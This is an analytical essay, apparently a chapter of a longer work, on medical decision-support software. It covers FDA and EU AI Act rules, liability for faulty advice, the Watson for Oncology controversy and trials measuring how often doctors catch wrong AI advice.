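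A developer could test the model's stated reasons by changing the facts it cites. If the model still recommends A when the same woman's kidney results are changed to normal, those results probably did not determine the recommendation. The FDA does not ask for this test. It says developers may sometimes need usability testing, but that would show whether doctors understand an explanation, not whether the explanation is true.

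A language model would fail the inputs criterion if it read scans. The FDA also says it will keep regulating software that bases a specific diagnosis on information nobody can trace to accepted sources, which may describe a model trained on a large part of the internet. But a general-purpose chatbot may not be a device at all, because whether a product is legally a device depends on what its maker intends it for. The FDA gives the example of an app that switches on a phone's light, which is a device only if its maker promotes it for something like examining patients. A company that never advertises its chatbot for medicine could similarly argue that the chatbot isn't a device, even if thousands of doctors use it.

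### Who pays for a mistake

A company that leaves the final decision to a doctor may avoid FDA regulation, and it may also face less risk from lawsuits. American courts had little experience with such cases when lawyers began writing about them in the 1980s. *Computer-Aided Medicine* (Mortimer, 1989) proposed how courts should divide the blame.

Strict liability may apply to software if it is a product, but if it is a service, the patient has to show negligence. Mortimer compared a program written for one hospital to a tailored suit. Negligence should apply to such a program, since the maker has only one customer and cannot spread the cost of mistakes over many. A mass-produced program is more like a suit off the rack, and strict liability makes more sense for it.

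| Situation | Standard Mortimer favoured |
|---|---|
| A doctor misuses a program or relies on it carelessly | Negligence by the doctor |
| A developer makes mistakes in a program written for one hospital | Negligence by the developer |
| A mass-produced program has a manufacturing defect | Strict liability for the maker |
| A mass-produced program has a design defect | Negligence by the maker |

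A manufacturing defect makes some copies differ from the maker's design, as when one disk is missing a rule. A design defect is a fault in the plan itself, so every copy has it. Most of the expert system failures in this history were design defects. If the invented urinary program went on sale, every copy would ignore pregnancy. Under Mortimer's scheme, the woman harmed by its advice would therefore have to prove that the developers were careless.

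The patient might find it easier to sue her doctor, who approved the prescription. If the program had displayed its three rules and a note that it did not consider pregnancy, the patient's lawyer could argue that any reasonable doctor would have noticed. If it had displayed only the drug's name, the doctor could more plausibly claim she had no way of knowing, and the developer would look worse for saying so little. Disclosure helps the doctor catch mistakes, but it also makes her look more responsible for those she misses. A developer could exploit this by disclosing more than anyone has time to read, so the FDA's new advice to avoid information overload is useful.

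The FDA's decision can also affect a patient's lawsuit. If the agency regulates a program as a device, the patient has a better argument that it is a product, which would allow a claim of strict liability. That argument is weaker if the program is exempt. Developers thus have both a regulatory and a legal reason to leave the final decision to the doctor, whether or not she is good at catching errors. Researchers have begun asking mock jurors how they would assign blame in such cases.

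*Where Does Responsibility Lie?* (2022) describes a similar effect in Australia, where the clinician's independent role helps shield developers from regulators' attention. Since 2021, Australia has exempted some decision support software from registration if it only makes recommendations to professionals, does not directly analyse images or signals from devices, and is not meant to replace clinical judgement. Unlike the American criteria, these do not require that the professional be able to review the basis of the advice. *From scanner to scalpel* (2026), on AI in radiology and neurosurgery, proposes assigning responsibilities at every stage of a system's life, which would leave a vendor with duties even after a doctor had approved the output.

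### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law treats the possibility of checking as a duty. Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for signs that something is wrong
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
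- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system and bring it safely to a stop.

The organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A hospital would not meet this requirement by giving the task to a junior doctor who is not allowed to overrule the software.

An American developer can avoid regulation by providing good explanations, whereas a European developer of high-risk software must provide for oversight and also meet other requirements, such as those on accuracy and risk management. The two systems also differ over what counts as a device. Thorogood and colleagues describe a 2017 ruling by the EU's highest court that software is a medical device if it uses a patient's data to detect drug interactions, contraindications or excessive doses. The FDA lists drug interaction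 alerts among its examples of software that can escape regulation if the professional can review the basis for them. MYCIN would almost certainly be a device in Europe, even for an infection that was not urgent. It would probably also count as AI, since the Act's definition can cover programs that reason from knowledge people have encoded.

Hospitals will have to wait for these protections. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as sorting emergency patients by urgency, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, including many medical devices.

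### The assumption that review works

The American rule exempts software because a doctor can check its advice, but nobody has to show that doctors who check it find the mistakes. The FDA recommends that developers describe their validation studies, which may show how often the software is wrong. Review helps only if the errors doctors catch outnumber the correct answers they reject, but the FDA does not ask for either number.

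The agency knows that review can fail, and its guidance describes doctors following incorrect advice or failing to act because no program prompted them. It therefore excludes urgent decisions, but a doctor with fifteen minutes per patient may also have no time to open a clinical study. Trials have since measured how often doctors accept wrong advice, and their results matter more to this rule than the wording of any criterion. A milder version of the objection applies to Article 14, which requires that people be able to doubt and override a system, because people with that ability may still not use it at the right moments.

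Regulators still have reasons to keep the exemption. The FDA cannot abolish it, because Congress wrote it into law. Reviewing every drug alert and treatment list would also divert staff from riskier products, as the informatics groups argued in 1997. Doctors already consult textbooks and journals that no agency has approved, and the FDA has long declined to regulate software that only stores and retrieves such material. Heavy regulation could also discourage developers from releasing useful programs, as Thorogood and colleagues warned, or from updating them.

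Some evidence supports the rule. In its 2024 report to Congress, the FDA reviewed published research, interviews, reports of harm and public comments, and found that the software the Act excludes brings patients more benefits than risks. But decision support is only one of the five groups of software in that finding, which range from billing systems to fitness apps. Unlike device makers, makers of excluded software do not have to report injuries, so the agency may never learn of some harm. The evidence also ends in July 2024, eighteen months before the FDA relaxed its policy on single recommendations and risk scores.

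## Watson for Oncology: selling a system with known limits

A doctor can check a program's advice much better if she knows where it tends to fail, and she usually has to learn this from the developer. IBM sold Watson for Oncology, a program that advised doctors on cancer treatment, to hospitals around the world while one of the company's senior doctors was warning managers that the advice was often inaccurate.

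IBM's Watson became famous in 2011, when it won the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. In 2012 IBM and Memorial Sloan Kettering, a leading cancer hospital in New York, agreed to train a version that would recommend treatments, and IBM began selling it a few years later. Hospital staff entered a patient's details, and the program marked possible treatments green (recommended), orange (worth considering) or red (not recommended). It also displayed supporting journal articles.

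### One hospital's preferences

In September 2017 the medical news site STAT published an investigation, which Scientific American reprinted as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*. IBM's publicity emphasised the large amount of data and literature behind Watson for Oncology, but the reporters found that its recommendations came entirely from a couple of dozen Sloan Kettering doctors.

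They watched three of these doctors and five IBM engineers train the program on bladder cancer. The doctors had to choose a colour for each treatment when a cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy, though there were few options and little evidence at that stage. One said she didn't know whether something should be green without evidence. The doctors continued because the program required an answer, so it was trained on their preferences rather than on data about which patients had lived longer.

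In this respect Watson was more like MYCIN than like the system described in its advertising, though it could not display the rule behind its advice, as MYCIN could. Taewoo Kang, a South Korean breast cancer surgeon, described cases in which Watson recommended a taxane, a chemotherapy drug, for patients whose cancer had not reached the lymph nodes, but displayed in support a study of patients whose cancer had. This could happen because the program chose the treatment and searched for articles separately. A doctor who read only the study's conclusion would have thought the advice well supported.

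STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018) also reported that the training cases were "synthetic", meaning Sloan Kettering doctors had invented the patients. In July 2017 there were 635 such cases for lung cancer and only 106 for ovarian cancer, and one or two doctors had trained the program for each type of cancer. The hospital replied that developers had started with real records, but that old records show old treatments, while invented cases can cover more options. That is a fair argument, but an invented patient has only the complications that somebody thought of, so testing on more invented patients may not reveal what the designers overlooked.

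By September 2017 more than 50 hospitals on five continents had agreements to use Watson, but only two in the United States had adopted it. It cost $200 to $1,000 per patient, depending on how many Watson products a hospital bought. Some customers misunderstood what they had bought. A doctor at Jupiter Medical Center in Florida told patients they were getting "a worldwide consultation". At a hospital in Mongolia with no cancer specialists, doctors followed the program's suggestions nearly 100% of the time.

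### Ninety-three per cent agreement

Most research on Watson measured "concordance", or how often its advice matched the doctors' own decisions. *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations* (Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues, 2018) compared its advice with that of a tumour board (a panel of specialists) at a hospital in Bengaluru, India, and reported agreement in 93% of 638 breast cancers. Its authors included three IBM employees and Edward Shortliffe, who had built MYCIN.

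The health informatics researcher Enrico Coiera criticized this figure in *Journal Review* (2018), pointing out that a case counted as agreement if the board's choice was either green or orange, and that the paper did not give the length of the orange lists. At the first comparison, agreement was 73%, and the board's choice was green in only 46% of cases. Because treatments had changed since 2014, the researchers then asked the board to reconsider the approximately 172 cases in which it had disagreed with Watson, without seeing Watson's advice. Roughly three-quarters of these became agreements.

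The board reconsidered only the cases in which it had disagreed with the program, so the rate of agreement could only rise. Suppose that they agree on 70 of 100 cases, and that a second review would reverse a fifth of the agreements and a fifth of the disagreements. Reviewing only the 30 disagreements would turn 6 of them into agreements, raising the rate to 76%. Reviewing all 100 cases would also turn 14 agreements into disagreements, and the rate would be 62%.

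The study also left out four tumour types that Watson had not been trained on, and two doctors decided how to describe each patient to the program. Coiera suspected that the doctors might have done the harder part of the work.

Results elsewhere varied widely. Zhou, Zeng and Li (2021), in *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application*, pooled nine studies and found that doctors' choices agreed with Watson's in 81.5% of cases if treatments marked orange were counted as agreement, and in 52.7% if they were not. In the seven studies with full data, doctors had chosen a treatment that Watson marked red in almost 10% of cases. Wu, Aseem and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, found that agreement ranged from 23.2% to 95.8% across 26 studies. The lowest figure came from Kim, Oh and colleagues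 (2018), in *Gene expression assay and Watson for Oncology for optimization of treatment*. Without the results of a gene test, Watson could not identify the patients who needed no chemotherapy.

Denmark's leading hospital tried Watson on 31 virtual patients. A doctor there, interviewed for *Concordance as evidence in the Watson for Oncology decision-support system* (Tupasela and Di Nucci, 2020), said its advice was "seriously flawed" in a third of cases, acceptable in another third, and fully matched the doctors' own in the rest. The doctors blamed Watson's reliance on American guidelines and studies, and the hospital did not buy the system.

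Even a sound figure of 93% would not show that patients did better. When the program recommends what the doctor would have chosen anyway, the treatment doesn't change, so nearly all the program's benefit and harm must come from the disagreements. Suppose two programs each agree with a board in 93 of 100 cases. In the other seven, one finds a better treatment and the other recommends a dangerous drug. Both programs have the same concordance, and a program that copied all the board's mistakes would score higher than either.

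*Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions* (Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues, 2021) used a better method, similar to MYCIN's blinded test of 1979. Oncologists at a Bangkok hospital compared Watson's recommendations with the treatments the hospital's doctors had actually given, without knowing which was which. Of 313 pairs, they found Watson's option unacceptable in 75 and the doctors' in 47. They judged acceptability by the hospital's own practice, which favoured its doctors, but IBM paid for the study and published it despite the unflattering result. The paper also cites a trial in which a tumour board using Watson changed 5% of its decisions on high-risk breast cancers, and its adherence to guidelines rose from 89% to 97%. This is closer to evidence of benefit, but it does not show that patients lived longer.

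Researchers now apply the same measure to language models. Wu and colleagues list 15 studies that compared language models' advice with that of cancer panels. Ten of the studies had fewer patients than the Danish hospital's 31.

### What IBM's managers had heard

In June and July 2017, Andrew Norden, an oncologist and deputy chief health officer of IBM's Watson Health division, gave two slide presentations that circulated widely among its managers. STAT later obtained parts of both. Norden reported that customers and IBM's medical specialists had found "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations".

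In one example, Watson recommended chemotherapy with bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding. Bevacizumab's label warns that it can cause fatal bleeding and that doctors should not give it to patients who are bleeding seriously. The slides did not mention any patient who had been harmed.

The company's public statements gave a very different impression:

| Subject | In public | In the 2017 slides |
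|---|---|---|
| Training | Product information from February 2017 referred to "thousands of historical cases" | Invented cases, too few of them, with numbers chosen without a statistician's advice |
| Doctors' opinions | The head of Watson Health said in June 2017 that doctors would revolt if she took it away | A doctor at the Jupiter hospital said they couldn't use it for most cases |
| Agreement studies | In December 2016 IBM presented the Indian results as reinforcing Watson's value | The design of such studies made negative findings unlikely |

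Norden also warned that a rigorous study would be "a very high-risk endeavor that could be embarrassing at best", because IBM was already selling the product.

IBM replied to STAT that it had improved the product in response to customers, issuing 11 new releases in a year and adding national guidelines. It said 230 hospitals were using Watson. IBM also called STAT's account out of date, according to HealthExec. Sloan Kettering believed that the bleeding man was part of IBM's testing and not a real patient, and said that the treating doctor had to make the decision.

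The hospital had a point, because testing is supposed to find dangerous errors, but developers normally hope to find them before the product is on sale. IBM's reply suggests that it corrected some faults, and basing the advice on standard guidelines was one of the remedies Norden had proposed. The reply does not explain why, two months before STAT's report, a senior vice-president still said that Watson had absorbed all of Sloan Kettering's data on past patients.

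IBM eventually stopped selling Watson for Oncology. In January 2022 it agreed to sell Watson Health's data and analytics business to the investment firm Francisco Partners, and the business became the company Merative. A year earlier, Suwanvecho and colleagues were still calling for studies of patients' long-term health.

### What IBM owed once it knew

IBM owed it to its customers to be at least as frank about Watson's failures as INTERNIST-1's developers had been about their own system's. Whether disclosure would have been enough depends on what doctors could have done with the information.

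Plain disclosure would probably have been enough to deal with Watson for Oncology's bias towards one New York hospital. The Danish oncologists noticed the bias themselves and declined to buy the program. If IBM had described the bias plainly, other hospitals could have made the same decision without a pilot study. For cases where nobody had trained the program at all, such as rare breast tumours, IBM needed to stop it from giving advice.

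IBM should have corrected a recommendation that could kill a bleeding patient. If it could not do so quickly, it should have switched off Watson's lung cancer advice until it did. A warning would have helped an oncologist, who should already know the danger of bevacizumab, but it would have been much less useful to a generalist who relied on Watson because she did not know the drugs.

Whether IBM should have withdrawn Watson is harder to judge. In the Mongolian hospital, the alternative was a doctor with little or no cancer training, and the program may well have been better on average, though nobody had measured this. But a developer can restrict a product to safe uses only if it knows which uses are safe, and Norden traced the errors to the training process as a whole. IBM's best course was probably to stop new sales to hospitals without specialists and run a proper trial in one of them.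 Norden rejected the idea that IBM should have been required to run a trial before selling, and asked whether anyone had ever run one on parachutes. The comparison is poor because the benefit of a parachute is obvious, whereas doctors disputed whether Watson was better than ordinary care.

Another weakness of telling the buyer about the program's limits is that the hospital pays for it, the doctor uses it and the patient bears the risk. The Jupiter doctor told IBM that the hospital had bought Watson partly "for marketing". That motive gives a hospital little reason to tell patients about the program's problems.

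Smith, Birchley and Ives (2024), in *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision-making*, argue that a "user beware" warning cannot transfer all of the developer's moral responsibility to the doctor:

1. The company chooses to build a system meant to influence treatment.
2. It can foresee that the system will sometimes give harmful advice.
3. It can also foresee that doctors will sometimes accept that advice without realising the danger.
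4. The company therefore shares responsibility for the harm.

They add that such a warning puts the doctor in an impossible position. The company tells her to double-check the system, but sells it by saying it can find things she would miss. If she cannot follow its reasoning, she may be blamed for either accepting bad advice or rejecting good advice.

Their argument is weaker when the doctor could easily have caught the mistake, and they accept that she is responsible if she follows obviously dangerous advice. It is stronger when the company already knows of a particular fault. IBM's staff had a list of unsafe recommendations Watson had made, so the company did not need to predict that it might make them.

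### Designers as a kind of clinician

Graber and Bailey (2016), in *The wizard behind the curtain*, go further and argue that people who design the reasoning of medical software are a kind of care provider. They compare the program to a consultant. A doctor can ignore a consultant's opinion, but the consultant is still responsible for giving a careful one. Designers, like consultants, are paid for expertise that someone applies to a particular patient, and their mistakes can harm that patient. The patient also gives up some control to the designer, usually without knowing it. Graber and Bailey conclude that designers have duties beyond ordinary business ethics to benefit patients and avoid harming them.

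Graber and Bailey respond to the objection that nobody considers a textbook author to be treating readers' patients. They argue that a book leaves the doctor to apply general facts to her patient, while an expert system applies them for her and usually hides the steps. They concede that a completely open program would reduce the designer's responsibility, though not remove it.

A more practical objection is that a developer's duty of care would be hard to enforce. Medical duties have force partly because a regulator can strike off an individual doctor. Smith and colleagues also want developers to accept a duty of care, but they think it would be nearly impossible to establish which technologist caused a particular bad recommendation. They prefer to hold the company responsible as a group, together with clinicians and hospitals.

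Watson fits the consultant comparison unusually well because practising oncologists had supplied its recommendations. They were in effect advising on patients in Mongolia whom they would never meet and, unlike a consultant, could not ask whether a patient was bleeding.

### The certainty trough

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who also studied the VIPER dispute, offered one explanation of why a product's sellers can be so much more confident in it than its makers. In *Inventing Accuracy*, his 1990 book on missile guidance, he described a "certainty trough", a dip in the graph of people's uncertainty about a technology against their distance from its development. The makers are fairly uncertain because they have seen the awkward results and the guesswork. Uncertainty is lowest among people who are committed to the technology but did not build it, such as managers and many users. It is highest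 among outsiders who distrust the whole enterprise or favour a rival.

Developers and oncologists at IBM confided to Norden that Watson for Oncology was "very limited". Mark Kris, who led its training at Sloan Kettering, admitted that keeping it up to date was a struggle. Executives and hospital managers had the most confidence in it. One of them, the head of a New Jersey hospital group, wrongly believed that Watson's database showed how doctors around the world treated colon cancer.

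The users fit this pattern less well. Oncologists in Florida used Watson regularly but had a low opinion of it, while the generalists in Mongolia almost always followed its advice. Users' knowledge of cancer seems to have mattered at least as much as their distance from the program's makers. The makers were not always doubtful, either. Andrew Seidman, another of the Sloan Kettering trainers, called the hospital's influence "a very unapologetic bias". Myanna Lahsen raised a similar objection in 2005 after studying climate scientists and finding some too attached to their own models to see the faults.

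Norden is the hardest person to place on MacKenzie's graph. In December 2016, in IBM's *Putting Watson to the Test for Cancer Care*, he praised the Indian study and explained away the 45% agreement on metastatic cancers by saying that "Watson wasn't wrong". Six months later he was telling managers that such studies were unlikely to produce bad news. He may have changed his mind, or he may have told different audiences different things. The graph describes what people believe, and a company's public statements are poor evidence of that. A hospital would have learned more from talking to the engineers than to executives.

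### Language models: fuller reports, fewer warnings

Makers of language models publish much more about their products' weaknesses than IBM did about Watson's. They usually release a "system card" with a major new model, which reports test results, including bad ones. OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025) scored models on 5,000 health conversations, using criteria written by 262 physicians. The company's best model at the time, o3, scored 60%, but its score fell by about a third when the researchers counted only the worst of 16 answers to each question. The lower score is useful to know because a patient normally asks once and cannot tell whether the answer is one of the better ones.

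Few patients will read such a paper, and AI models' medical answers now carry fewer warnings. In *A systematic analysis of declining medical safety messaging in generative AI models* (2025), Sonali Sharma, Ahmed Alaa and Roxana Daneshjou tested models from different years on the same 500 medical questions and 1,500 medical images. They counted how often the output included a disclaimer, such as a statement that the model could not replace a doctor. The share fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025 for the questions, and from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025 for the images.

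There are some reasons to drop these disclaimers. The models had become more accurate, and people soon stop reading a warning that appears under every answer. "I am not a doctor" is also a poor disclosure, because it applies equally to the model's best and worst answers. Smith and colleagues' argument implies that it would not relieve the company of responsibility even if it appeared every time. But it was often the only reminder of the model's limits in the answer itself, and a fluent answer invites even more trust than ELIZA's stock phrases did.

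In January 2026 OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health, which lets people connect their medical records to the chatbot. The company said the product was meant to support medical care, not replace it, and was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. That statement describes the product's purpose, which matters to regulators, but users cannot learn from it what the product gets wrong.

The user of such a product is often the patient, so a warning to the user reaches the person at risk. But a patient is less able than a doctor to act on a vague warning. If she asks about a drug dose, the product would help her more by showing how often the model got doses wrong in its maker's own tests, and which facts about her it would need to get her dose right.

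## Trials of how well doctors catch wrong advice

Telling doctors about a program's limits, or letting them overrule it, protects patients only if the doctors notice when its advice is wrong. American and European rules on medical software both assume that they often will. Researchers have tested whether they do, usually by deliberately adding errors to the advice and counting how many the doctors catch.

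*Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes a definition by Mosier and colleagues that separates two kinds of mistake caused by automation bias. In an omission error, a person fails to notice a problem because the machine did not detect it. In a commission error, a person wrongly follows a machine's prompt. Suppose a program marks suspicious spots on mammograms. A radiologist who overlooks a tumour because the program did not mark it makes an omission error, and one who orders a biopsy of healthy tissue because the program marked it makes a commission error. Omission errors are probably harder to prevent by review, because the radiologist has no mark to question when the program misses a tumour.

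### Computer prompts on mammograms

Programs of this kind came into use in the late 1990s. In 2004 Eugenio Alberdi, Lorenzo Strigini and colleagues published an experiment with British film readers, using mammograms on which the program had missed an unusually large share of the cancers. Readers who saw the program's prompts found far fewer of the cancers it had missed than a similar group who read without prompts. They apparently took the absence of a prompt as evidence that there was no cancer. In 2013 the same group reported that prompts slightly helped weaker readers find easy cancers but made the best readers worse at finding difficult ones.

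Kate Goddard, Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt reviewed the wider evidence in 2012. They estimated that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. If doctors working alone would get 20 cases in 100 wrong, they would get about 25 wrong if given wrong advice.

Some later experiments found much larger effects. In one by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The AI product did not exist, and a real one that was wrong this often might soon lose its users'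 confidence.

Doctors also accept wrong advice about real diagnoses they could check for themselves. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) that a computer had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drug treatment.

### When outcomes contradict the advice

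A doctor who misses an error in the advice may still discover it from how her patients fare. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether physicians learn from such results.

In two online experiments, with 105 and 118 physicians, each physician treated 60 fictitious patients who had an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. At the end, the physician rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

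The labels had no bearing on recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, so the correct rating was 50 for both groups. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it was useless and the correct rating was 0.

| Experiment and label | Share of patients treated | Average rating of the drug | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug works, high sensitivity | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
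| Drug works, low sensitivity | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Drug useless, high sensitivity | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Drug useless, low sensitivity | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the physicians' own decisions made the labels look right. On these averages, about 65% of the "high sensitivity" patients recovered, compared with 48% of the others, entirely because the physicians had treated more of the "high sensitivity" patients. To notice this, a physician had to compare treated and untreated patients with the same label, but each had typically left only three "high sensitivity" patients untreated. When physicians had split their patients more evenly between treatment and no treatment, their ratings were on average almost exactly right.

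The physicians' error in the second experiment is harder to excuse, because they had plenty of evidence that people recovered without the drug. A typical physician left 19 of the 30 "low sensitivity" patients untreated and saw about 13 of them recover, yet still rated the drug as moderately effective.

The physicians had no medical knowledge of the disease, and nobody told them whether the AI system had passed any tests. Vinas and colleagues accept that following the labels may have been a sensible default, but argue that the ratings of the drug should still have reflected the recoveries. It is also unclear how much the mention of AI mattered, because their earlier study, on members of the public, found the same pattern without presenting the labels as the work of an AI system. Doctors may defer to any label that looks official.

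In the first experiment, physicians also rated the AI system's reliability and answered questions about their attitudes to AI, but neither measure predicted how they treated their patients. A hospital therefore cannot assume that its sceptical doctors are more likely to catch mistakes.

### Twenty hours of training

Teaching doctors how language models go wrong might help them catch wrong advice. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. The trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran from June to August 2025.

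The 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o along with their usual sources. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations. Three physicians who did not know which group an answer came from scored the diagnoses and the reasoning behind them.

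Physicians who received unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those who received flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. Because the flawed advice contained errors in only half of the cases, the gap on those cases was probably about twice as large. About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so being free to ignore it gave limited protection.

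The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the training helped. It also had no group working without ChatGPT, so it cannot show whether flawed advice left the physicians worse off than no advice. A model that was wrong in half of its cases would be a poor product by current standards, but doctors should also find it easier to suspect.

Advice designed to mislead can do more damage. In *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?*, Hudes reports on a 2026 preprint in which 225 physicians received cases with AI advice attached. They made a harmful choice in 49.4% of the decisions where the advice steered them towards harm, and in 2.0% of those where it did not.

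### Citations that make a wrong answer convincing

A common proposal for making language models safer is to have them cite sources that the doctor can read. This is close to the American legal requirement that a professional be able to review the basis of a recommendation. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested the proposal with CORA, a system that searches dermatology guidelines and textbooks and then has a language model answer from the passages it finds.

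Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease. For each question, the physician first chose an answer alone, then saw CORA's answer with the passages it cited, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and kept or changed the original choice. Unlike the Pakistani trial, this one used errors the model made on its own.

The 46 physicians' average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw CORA's answers. Across 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Thirty-seven physicians improved and one got worse.

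The cases in which CORA was right and the physician wrong, or the reverse, are more revealing:

| | Physician thought a citation supported CORA | Physician thought no citation did |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong at first: she switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| CORA wrong, physician right at first: she kept her own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

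Physicians were very good at resisting a wrong answer when its citations looked irrelevant, but when a citation seemed to support it, they gave up a correct answer about two-thirds of the time. They often failed to notice when a passage was about the right disease and drug but didn't establish the claim. The same thing had happened with Watson for Oncology, which displayed studies of patients unlike the one it was advising on.

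These percentages are rough, because the second row covers only 48 decisions. Chanda and colleagues also did not vary the citations experimentally. Wrong answers with convincing citations may have been more tempting even without them, and some physicians may have judged a citation supportive because they had already accepted CORA's answer. The study had no version of CORA without citations, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the citations and how much from thinking about the question again.

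### When review improves on the system alone

The condition for a doctor's review to improve on a program alone, if all mistakes are equally harmful, was

e × c > (1 − e) × w

with e for the program's error rate, c for the share of its errors that she corrects and w for the share of its correct advice that she overrules. Chanda and colleagues published enough counts to fill in these values for their physicians:

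| | Physician's final answer right | Physician's final answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA right | 577 | 67 | 644 |
| CORA wrong | 31 | 61 | 92 |
| Total | 608 | 128 | 736 |

CORA was wrong in 92 of 736 decisions, so e is 12.5%. The physicians ended with the right answer in 31 of those 92, so c is 34%. They ended with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 decisions where CORA was right, so w is 10.4%. The left side of the condition is 4.2% and the right side is 9.1%. Review therefore lowered accuracy by almost five percentage points, from 87.5% for CORA alone to 82.6% for the physicians who had seen its answers.

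Let e be the program's error rate, c the chance that a reviewer corrects a wrong answer, and w the chance that a reviewer changes a right answer to a wrong one. Review helps only if c is more than (1 − e) ÷ e times w. At an error rate of 12.5%, c had to be more than seven times w, but for these physicians it was about three times w. Reviewers with the same c and w would improve only on a program that was wrong more than about 24% of the time.

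The condition changes if some mistakes are worse than others. The physicians corrected 31 errors and introduced 67, so their review would still have been worthwhile if the errors they corrected were, on average, more than about 2.2 times as harmful as those they introduced. This is quite possible in a hospital, where a reviewer may be best at catching plainly dangerous advice. Multiple-choice results can't show whether it is true, because every wrong answer is scored equally.

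The comparison also favoured CORA. The researchers used only the questions for which CORA had rated the evidence from its search as sufficient, which were fewer than half of the original set. Each question came with the relevant facts written out, so the physicians could not add anything they might have learned by examining a patient.

### Doctors with a model and doctors without one

A hospital deciding whether to give its doctors a language model needs a different comparison, between doctors who use the model and doctors who don't. The evidence from such comparisons is more encouraging, although an early trial was disappointing.

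Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave a random half of 50 physicians access to GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. Each physician had an hour for up to six written cases. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians who had GPT-4 evidently made little use of its better answers.

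Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, summarise two later trials that found clearer benefits. In a 2025 trial on managing patients' care, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer. In a 2026 trial on diagnosis, physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. The physicians with AI did not clearly beat the AI alone in either trial.

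Reviews that pool many experiments show the same pattern. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 52 clinical studies. Clinicians with AI performed seven percentage points better than clinicians alone, but fewer than half of the teams beat both the clinician and the AI working separately, according to Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*. An analysis of 106 experiments, not limited to medicine, found that working together improved results when people were better than the model and worsened results when the model was better, according to the medical reference service epocrates.

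*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examines the 74 studies behind that broader analysis and argues that its conclusion is too pessimistic, because most of the experiments lacked features that would let people learn when to rely on the AI. A doctor who uses one program for a year might well judge it better than a volunteer who sees six cases, but she would need informative feedback. The physicians in the experiments by Vinas and colleagues learned the outcome for every patient and still trusted the labels, partly because they had seldom tried the alternative.

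### Better diagnoses in Nairobi

All of these comparisons measured answers or decisions. The Kenyan trial reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) also measured what happened to patients. It took place in 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers with a three-year diploma provide most of the care. The program, AI Consult, used GPT-4o to read what the officer typed during a consultation and showed a green, yellow or red signal with comments. The officer could accept, change or ignore the suggestions.

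The researchers randomly assigned 103 officers to work with or without the program, and enrolled 9,691 patients. A panel of family physicians reviewed the records of 2,000 visits. The odds that the panel judged a diagnosis appropriate were 74% higher with the program, and the odds for a treatment plan were 71% higher. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), an earlier study in the same group of clinics, similarly found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

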